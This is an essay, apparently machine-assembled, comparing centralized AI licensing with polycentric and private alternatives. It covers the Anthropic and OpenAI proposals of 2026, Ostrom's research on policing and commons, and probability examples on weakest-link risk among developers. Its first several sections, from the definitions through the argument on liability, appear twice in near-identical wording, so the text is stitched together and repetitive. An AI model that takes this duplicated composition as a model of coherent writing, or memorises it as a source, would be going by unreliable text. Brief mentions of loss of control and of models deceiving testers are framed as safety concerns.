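# Polycentric and private alternatives to centralized AI licensing

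## What is AI licensing, and what do its critics propose instead?

Under AI licensing, a company may not train or release an AI model until a public authority permits it. Governments license new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear plants this way. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed similar treatment for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Critics would rather divide oversight among private certifiers, industry bodies, courts, insurers and competing governments. Much of what they propose is private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules through contracts, standards, insurance or membership. Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for systems in which several centres of authority decide independently but take account of one another under shared rules.

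An AI licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before going ahead. People often call any binding rule on AI "licensing", which muddles the argument, because most such rules don't require permission. A disclosure duty only obliges the developer to publish something, such as its safety plan. An audit duty obliges it to let an outsider check its work. A penalty, whether a fine or an award of damages, costs it money once something has gone wrong.

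In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a framework for federal law that combines these instruments. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

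That last power comes closest to a licence, but a developer can carry on until the agency blocks it, whereas a licence makes the developer wait for approval. A slow or understaffed agency therefore holds everything up under licensing, but lets everything through if it only has the power to block.

### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

Licensing entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", in a statement reported in The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

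The best-known academic version of the idea is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what companies were building, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licensing. Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a bill under which an independent body would license and audit developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

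Anthropic mostly asked for transparency rules in the years that followed, and backed state bills of that kind in California, New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed course in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the June 2026 framework. Citing experience with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack had unsettled the security industry, he called for mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that models should have to pass inspection before release, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities itself so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

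### The two texts of 30 November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a federal law built on five principles. Two of them would impose duties on companies without giving anyone the power to stop a model. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using one internally, and before they release one. They would also have to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

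Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the other principles, which include powers to stop the training, use or release of AI models. A government agency, or a third party with government authorisation, would test and audit models. If a model posed a risk that society could not accept, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to block its training, its use inside the company or its release. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involved. The authorities could also block training or deployment of models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted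 in Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

Most of this is a power to block rather than a licence in the strict sense. The waiting period comes closest to a licence because it forbids something automatically, but it expires unless the agency acts. The threshold rule would become a licence if Congress made companies prove their safeguards before crossing the threshold. Even so, it is a large grant of power because it covers training runs that the public never sees.

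Amodei also wants federal law to act mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would leave existing liability law in place, so a company that followed every rule could still lose in court if it had been careless. Anthropic has begun trying a 14-day waiting period of its own, and Amodei wants the law to require one at least four times as long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remark that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which is one reason a company might not wait that long alone.

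A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other evaluations.

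The memo would give government no powers, and its standards would rest on agreement among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would lie, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity, the proposed measure, is hard to compare between labs. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The memo does not reject public regulation, but it does not include the licensing agency that Altman asked senators for in 2023.

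Both texts appeared weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that goes further than licensing and would outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

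### Why advocates want control before harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it, such as smoke from a factory. With AI, the cost may be a small chance of a very large harm. Some invented figures show how that affects a developer's choice.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $3 billion by skipping three more months of testing, but doing so would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion in harm to strangers. The expected harm is $5 billion, so skipping the testing would leave the world $2 billion worse off on average, but a company that counts only its own money would still do it.

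Two kinds of control could change the company's decision. After-harm control makes the company pay for the harm it causes. If it expected to pay the full $5 trillion, it would count the $5 billion as its own cost and finish the tests. This is attractive because the company, which knows most about its model, decides which tests are worth doing, so no official has to know. Before-harm control forbids the release until the tests are done. It works even on a company that could never pay for the harm, but someone outside the company has to know what to test for and when the result is good enough.

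Advocates of licensing say that liability, the first method, fails for the worst risks from AI. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that the state limits shareholders' losses to what they invested on the understanding that the firm's harms to others are insured, regulated or otherwise made good. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance policies, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the damage. But money cannot repair a catastrophic or existential harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The article puts Anthropic's expected valuation near $2 trillion. If that were the most the company in the example could lose, its expected payment would be $2 billion, less than the $3 billion it gains by skipping the tests.

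Amodei reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. He disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough, and asks for regulation on top of it, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

This seems to me the strongest argument for licensing, but it proves less than its advocates sometimes think. If some harms can't be repaired, control has to come before them, but that doesn't mean a government agency has to exercise it. An insurer that refuses cover or a certifier that refuses a certificate also acts before anyone gets hurt, though it is unclear whether such a refusal would stop a determined company.

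## What is AI licensing, and what do its critics propose instead?

AI licensing forbids a company from training or releasing an AI model until a public authority permits it. Governments license new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear plants this way. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed licensing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics would rather divide oversight among private certifiers, industry bodies, courts, insurers and competing governments. Much of what they propose is private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules through contracts, standards, insurance or membership. Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for systems in which several centres of authority decide independently but take account of one another under shared rules.

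An AI licence requires a developer to get permission before going ahead. People often call any binding rule on AI "licensing", which confuses the argument, because most such rules let the developer proceed without permission. A disclosure duty only requires it to publish something, such as its safety plan. An audit duty requires it to let an outsider check its work. A penalty, whether a fine or an award of damages, costs it money once something has gone wrong.

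In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for federal law that combines several of these instruments. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

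The power to block comes closest to a licence, but it lets a developer proceed until someone stops it, whereas a developer that needs a licence must wait for the agency to decide. A slow or understaffed agency therefore delays everything under licensing, but lets everything through if it only has the power to block.

### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

Licensing for frontier AI entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported a statement in which Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

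In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what companies were building, and ways to make companies comply, possibly including licensing. Two months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a bill under which an independent body would license and audit developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. People harmed by AI would still be able to sue. Congress did not enact any of the framework's proposals.

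Anthropic mostly asked for transparency rules in the years that followed, and backed such bills in California, New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed course in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the June 2026 framework. He cited the experience with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity, and called for mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that models should pass inspection before release, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

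### The two texts of 30 November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a federal law built on five principles. Two of them would impose duties on companies without giving anyone the power to stop a model. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using one internally, and before they release one. They would also have to give independent evaluators access close to an employee's.

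Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the other principles, which include powers to stop the development or use of AI models. A government agency, or a third party with government authorisation, would test and audit models. If a model posed a risk that society could not accept, the authorities could use a defined procedure to block its release, its training or its use inside the company. A company would have to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involved. Lastly, the authorities could block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in Deutscher's *Dario Amodei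 outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

Most of this is a power to block, not a licence in the strict sense. The waiting period comes closest to a licence because it forbids something automatically, but it expires unless the agency acts. The threshold rule would become a licence if Congress required companies to prove their safeguards before crossing the threshold. Even so, this gives the agency a lot of power, since it covers training runs that the public never sees.

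Amodei also wants federal law to act mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would leave existing liability law in place, so a company that had followed every rule could still lose in court if it had been careless. Anthropic has begun to try its own 14-day waiting period, and Amodei wants the law to require one at least four times as long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remark that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which is one reason a company might not wait that long on its own.

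A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other evaluations.

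Their memo would give government no new powers, and its standards would rest on agreement among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would lie, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity, the proposed yardstick, is hard to compare between labs. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, and the plan he has now signed does not include one, though it should not be read as a rejection of public regulation.

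Both texts appeared weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than licensing and outlaw superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

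### Why advocates want control before harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who choose an activity and profit from it, such as the damage from factory smoke. With AI, the cost may be a small chance of very large harm.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $3 billion by skipping three more months of testing, but skipping them adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion in harm to others. The expected harm is $5 billion, so skipping the testing leaves the world $2 billion worse off on average, but a company that considers only its own profit would still skip it.

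There are two ways to change its decision. After-harm control makes the company pay for the harm it causes. If it expected to pay the full $5 trillion, it would count the $5 billion as its own cost and finish the tests. No official has to know which tests are worth doing, because the company, which knows most about its model, decides that itself. Before-harm control forbids the release until the company has finished the tests. This works even on a company that could never pay for the harm, but someone outside the company has to know what to test for and when the result is good enough.

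Advocates of licensing argue that controls applied only after harm fail against the worst risks from AI. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, bases this argument on limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose no more than they put in. The state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the firm's harms to others. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance policies, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the damage. These work only if money can repair the harm, which it cannot do when the harm is catastrophic or existential, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The article puts Anthropic's valuation in its planned share sale near $2 trillion. If that were the most the company in the example could lose, its expected payment would be $2 billion, less than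 the $3 billion it gains by skipping the tests.

Amodei reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. He disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough and asks for regulation as well, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The argument from irreversible harm is strong, but its advocates sometimes conclude too much from it. If some harms can't be repaired, control has to come before them, but that doesn't mean a government agency has to exercise it. An insurer that refuses cover or a certifier that refuses a certificate also acts before anyone gets hurt, though such a refusal might not stop a determined company.

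### Why critics distrust a single authority

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued for private governance in a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He now has an interest to declare, since he was Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI when he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Ball argues that nobody knows how to formally evaluate an AI system's safety or reliability, or can say more than vaguely what the rules should achieve. He thinks government should generally stay away from objectives it cannot define. He also thinks the first rules will probably be wrong and the right ones will differ between industries, so somebody has to experiment.

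Citizens want government's rules to be predictable and hard to change, because government can seize property and imprison people. Ball approves of this stability, but it leaves government badly placed to revise its rules as it learns. A private body has no such powers, so it can revise its rules safely. Once practice has shown what works, government can write it into law, or leave the private bodies in place and supervise them.

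Ball compares present AI policy to a debate about environmental permits aboard a spacecraft bound for Mars, whose crew doesn't yet know how to produce food and water. A reader replied in a comment on the essay that some of the proposed AI rules exist to keep the crew alive, and that Ball treats these like any other paperwork. The objection is fair, because not knowing the right rule justifies experimenting only where people can survive a failed experiment. But Ball admits that trusting the field to govern itself is a risk, and he asks for transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies.

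The knowledge problem also arises in deciding which AI systems need a licence. The usual proposal is to require one when training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that a system's capabilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, so such a threshold may soon be out of date. They would still regulate by statute, but would apply it to large developers as companies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, also worries about premature rules, but adds that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He proposes that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them.

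Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has for more than a year accused Anthropic of seeking capture, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts.

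A single authority's errors also affect every developer. If its tests overlook one way a model can fail, every model it approves may fail that way, and if it wrongly forbids a safe design, nobody gets the chance to show that the design was safe. Rival checkers would make different mistakes, but that helps only if a developer has to satisfy several of them. Suppose each of five checkers independently misses a dangerous model one time in ten. A developer that needs all five approvals would get the model through once in 100,000 attempts, while a developer that needs only one approval and can try all five checkers would succeed about 41% of the time.

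### The alternatives side by side

The table compares a licence with the five main alternatives. "Who pays" refers to the cost of checking, except under liability, where it refers to damages.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who pays | What happens to a violator | State power it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, for comparison | A public authority | The authority, or testers it authorises | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | It may not train or release the model | An agency that can forbid and punish |
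| Competing certifiers | Each certifier, perhaps within goals that government sets | The certifier that the developer picks | The developer | It loses its certificate and whatever legal or commercial advantage came with it | Approval and removal of certifiers; a law or contract that makes the certificate matter |
| Industry body | The members, through the body | The body's staff, or experts from other members | Members, through dues | Criticism, fines or expulsion | A duty to belong; a regulator that can overrule the body |
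| Liability | Legislatures and courts, often case by case | Victims' lawyers and the courts, after harm | The developer, if it loses | It pays damages | Courts that can demand evidence and seize assets |
| Insurance | Insurers, in the terms of their policies | The insurer, before and during cover | The developer, through premiums | Dearer cover, or none | Liability law; perhaps a duty to insure and a public promise to cover the largest losses |
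| Competing jurisdictions | Each state or country | Its own agencies and courts | Its taxpayers and the firms it regulates | Local penalties, or exclusion from that market | Several governments with full powers; rules on whose law applies |

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column. Unless membership is mandatory, a developer can leave an industry body whose decision it dislikes. The companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 are likewise not bound by it. The private arrangements also depend on one another. An insurer has little reason to inspect a developer unless a court might make that developer pay, and a certificate is worth more if insurers or judges take it into account.

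For that reason, most serious proposals are hybrids. Ball wants government to oversee his private bodies. Amodei would let licensed third parties do the testing, while keeping a role for state law and the courts. These third parties would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI certifiers that a government has licensed or designated. The Common Dreams article advocates outright licensing, but also liability and financial backstops. The proposals differ over the power to stop a model. Amodei wants a public authority to have that power now, while Ball would first let private bodies find out which rules are worth enforcing.

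## When do many centres of authority govern better than one?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, brought the word "polycentric" into social theory in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). His main example was science. Scientists choose their own problems and adjust their work to what others publish, without direction from above, and they share general standards of evidence. Polanyi doubted that a planner could do as well, because each adjustment depends on the others and no central office could keep track of them all.

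Ten years later, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities. A metropolitan area usually contained many small governments, and reformers wanted to merge them into a single large one, which the three called "Gargantua". They argued that independent governments can form a working system if they compete, make contracts with one another and take their disputes to some common authority. A small town might buy a service from a larger neighbour and change supplier if the service was poor. They did not claim that every metropolis worked this way, and left that question to researchers.

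A decade later, Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* made a general system of rules part of the definition of a polycentric system. Courts and legislatures therefore belong inside such a system, and a critic of licensing can't cite the theory as a case for doing without the state.

### What the police studies found

In the early 1970s, national commissions urged most small American police departments to merge into larger ones. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, tested that advice with colleagues at Indiana University. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes their first comparison, in Indianapolis.

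Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence were independent towns on the edge of Indianapolis, each with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers. Each town bordered a very similar neighbourhood policed by the Indianapolis force, which had more than 1,100 officers serving nearly 500,000 people. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses, so differences in policing were less likely to reflect differences between residents. The researchers surveyed people in all six.

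The large Indianapolis force did not beat any of the small ones on any measure. People in its neighbourhoods suffered more crime, got help less often, waited longer for the police and rated them lower. The cost comparison was less clear. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per head across the whole city but, by the researchers' estimate, only $10.72 in the three neighbourhoods, against $12.76 in the towns. By that estimate, the towns paid about 19% more for a better service, and Whitaker and colleagues drew no conclusion about efficiency.

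Other researchers repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and got the same result on service. In Chicago, the city police spent about 14 times as much per head in three poor black neighbourhoods as two similar black villages nearby spent on their own police. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were no more likely to report good experiences.

A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis had more mixed results. Medium-sized police departments did best on some measures and the smallest on others. In 79% of the neighbourhoods with a department of 11 to 76 officers, residents were more likely than average to say that the police came very quickly. The same was true in 33% of the neighbourhoods with a department of ten officers or fewer, and in 9% of those with a department of more than 400.

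Elinor Ostrom and Roger Parks later found that the right number of suppliers depends on the task. Metropolitan areas with many patrol forces were more efficient, and so were those with few suppliers of radio communication and crime laboratories. Similarly, many AI oversight bodies might share one or two secure facilities for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, because such facilities are expensive and need rare skills.

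These studies mostly measured what residents noticed, such as slow police response, so they are not evidence about dangers that nobody has yet experienced. The Indiana studies also supported community policing, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that later research found this reform generally ineffective once many cities adopted it. The paper attributes this to the way federal, state and local forces manoeuvred around one another.

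### Rules that users make for themselves

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. It is hard to keep people away from these, and whatever one person takes, another can't have. Edella Schlager compared 44 groups of inshore fishers, none managed by a government, and found that 33 had made their own rules about who could fish where. Standard theory, by contrast, predicted that users would ruin such a resource unless a government stepped in.

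The particular rules varied so much that Ostrom gave up looking for the best ones. She looked instead for general features that lasting arrangements had and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. There are eight:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more.
- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
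- The monitors are users, or answer to users.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies sit inside larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that had tested these principles, and about two-thirds supported them.

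The economists Bruce Benson and Edward Stringham go further and argue that private rules can work with little or no help from the state. Benson's *The Enterprise of Law* (1990) draws on medieval merchants who ran their own courts and refused to trade with anyone who ignored a judgment, though historians dispute how independent those courts were. Stringham's *Private Governance* (2015) describes the stock market of seventeenth-century Amsterdam, where the authorities banned short sales, in which a trader sells shares he doesn't yet own, and the courts would not enforce them. Traders made these contracts anyway and mostly kept them, because nobody would deal again with a broker who refused to pay.

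This is good evidence that reputation can replace a court among people who trade repeatedly and spot a broken promise at once. AI companies and their business customers are often in that position. But the Amsterdam brokers used their boycott to protect each other, and it gave them no reason to protect people who never came to the market.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Carlisle and Gruby (2019), in *Polycentric Systems of Governance*, warn that having many centres does not guarantee good results. They expect good results when, among other things, the centres' authority matches the extent of the problem, general rules bind all of them, and they can learn from one another, hold each other to account and resolve conflicts. A commentary published by UC Davis also argues against treating polycentric systems as good in themselves, and considers which structures work in which settings.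 Five conditions matter especially for frontier AI.

The centres need shared rules that bind them all. American developers share courts and general liability law, but the White House accord that some of them signed is not binding. No common court can stop both an American developer and a Chinese one.

They also need feedback, which is much scarcer for catastrophes than for police work. If a set of rules leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is still about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Under rules ten times safer, the chance is 99%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of which rules are better. Near misses and test results can provide some of the missing feedback if developers report them. Penalties that start low are also hard to transfer, because they make sense only where a first offence can't destroy the fishery.

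Monitoring is easier among fishers, who can see each other's boats, than among AI developers, who can't see into a rival's training run. The public also can't see a model that a company uses only internally. Outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, which Amodei wants the law to require, would help a good deal.

Having many centres of authority also lets people leave one for another. Someone who dislikes her town's police can move to the next town, an option central to Tiebout's model of local government. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates self-governing AI agents that can join or leave a centre of authority, and those that a centre has exploited leave it first. Customers can leave an AI developer in the same way, but bystanders can't escape an engineered pandemic by moving.

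Lastly, the people who make a decision should bear the losses it causes. Fishers who empty their waters lose their own livelihoods. An AI company's executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a reason to avoid one, but nearly all of the loss would fall on other people.

Frontier AI comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions for everyday harms, such as unreliable products or leaked data, because customers notice, complain and switch providers. It currently fails most of them for catastrophes. Better reporting and access would improve feedback and monitoring, but no reform would let bystanders opt out of the risk.

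### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) argues that waiting for a climate treaty is riskier than acting at many levels at once. By then, ten American states had set up a joint carbon market, and the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had pledged to cut emissions. Such efforts add up, and many bring enough local benefit, through cheaper heating or cleaner air, to justify their cost.

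She still thought a treaty necessary and listed five weaknesses of action without one: polluting activity moves to places with looser rules, policies conflict, unqualified people certify projects, firms exploit the rules, and some contribute nothing. One study she cited looked at 93 projects that had applied for carbon credits. In most cases, the consultants who checked them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each.

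Her argument works for climate change because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so an extra tonne cut by one city makes up for a tonne that another fails to cut. Not every danger is like this. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) separates goods that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the best single effort or on the weakest. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. If safety depends on the strength of one wall, every builder's work counts. If attackers come over the lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

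Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-effort goods least, because nobody can rely on others to make up for his own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) showed the least free riding on weakest-effort goods and the most on best-effort goods.

That is encouraging for voluntary AI safety, but it depends on how alike the developers are. In Varian's model, each party gains a value v if the system works, which happens with probability P. Each unit of effort x costs the party c, so it chooses x to maximize vP − cx. If P depends on the lowest effort, the party with the lowest ratio of v to c sets the level for everyone. When all the parties are identical, they voluntarily choose the effort that is best for the group, however many there are. When they differ, adding parties makes the system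 less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with a very low ratio. Varian also assumes that the parties suffer all the losses from failure, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders.

Suppose five independent developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. If one of the five cuts corners and has a 5% chance instead, the total rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.999^4), or about 5.4%. Making the other four perfectly safe would then lower it only to 5%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% if all five are careful and about 42% if one is reckless.

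This isn't a pure case of weakest effort, since every developer adds something to the total risk. But a careful developer can't reduce the risk it creates below zero, so it can't make up for a reckless one the way one city can offset another's emissions. A voluntary body that persuades four developers out of five may therefore achieve very little.

Varian's remedy for weakest-effort goods is a common standard of care, under which anyone who falls short must pay for the others' losses. If the rest meet the standard, each party does best by meeting it too. This can work without a licence, but only if the standard covers everyone and any party that falls short can pay.

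Safety research is closer to a best-effort good. If one laboratory invents and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use it. Having many independent teams is an advantage because only one has to succeed. But Hirshleifer also expects the most free riding on goods of this kind, which is a reason to fund the research publicly even if one rejects public licensing.

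### Does diversity protect against a regulator's mistakes?

Critics of licensing also point to the damage that a single regulator's mistake can do. Dividing developers among several regulators limits that damage in many cases, but it helps less when any one developer can cause a catastrophe.

Suppose one regulator writes the tests for the same five developers, and there is a 10% chance that the tests have a blind spot, which would raise each developer's yearly risk from 0.1% to 5%. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then about 2.7% on average. If each developer instead has its own regulator, with the same 10% chance of a blind spot, independent of the others, the average is slightly higher, at about 2.9%. The chance that at least one regulator has a blind spot rises from 10% to 41%, and one blind spot may be enough for a catastrophe.

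When regulators use different sets of tests, someone comparing them may notice that one set misses a danger that another catches. If comparison removes half of the blind spots before they do any harm, the yearly risk drops to about 1.7%, well below the single regulator's figure. For this to work, the regulators would have to share results quickly, and developers would have to let them. A rule that every developer must satisfy several independent testers would protect people more directly, but somebody with authority over all the developers would have to impose it.

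Diversity is more clearly useful when a regulator wrongly forbids something safe, because a developer under another regulator can still try it.

### One centre or many for AI?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*, look for lessons in the history of international institutions. A central body can carry more political weight, save governments from attending many overlapping forums, and stop them from taking each issue to whichever forum suits them. It can also be slow, hard to reform and too weak, because governments may dilute its rules to get everyone to join. They conclude that whether to centralise depends on how the central institution is designed, and that a bad one that nobody can change could be worse than fragmentation.

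More recent writers tend to favour many centres. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on James Scott's argument that large state schemes fail when they suppress practical local knowledge, which is close to Ball's reason for distrusting early regulation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries to support networks over a single point of control. The analogy is reasonable for that paper's subject, making different countries' AI rules compatible. But no single boat could quickly wipe out the fisheries Ostrom studied, so her research is a weaker guide to AI risks where one actor could do sudden, widespread harm.

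According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), many centres find suitable rules faster and are harder to capture, because several bodies can veto decisions. They are harder to capture if a developer needs every centre's consent, but if it may choose its regulator, the industry has to capture only one. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes spreading oversight across developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators, courts and the public, so that safety doesn't rest on "a single fragile layer". Each centre would have a different job, and enforcement would stay with regulators and legal institutions.

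*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and set their own rules on everything else. Dividing authority by type of problem is more convincing than a general preference for one centre or for many, and the five-developer example supports it. Different rules can compete and improve where harm stays local and people can see it, but where one developer can cause harm everywhere, all developers need the same minimum of care. Several governments could adopt that minimum and several private bodies could check it, so it need not be a licence from a single agency. But somebody must be able to stop a developer that refuses to comply, because if only four of the five observe the minimum, almost all of the 5.4% remains.

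## How would competing private regulators work?

If a minimum standard binds every developer, someone still has to turn it into tests and carry them out. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give both jobs to private companies that compete for developers' business. They first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

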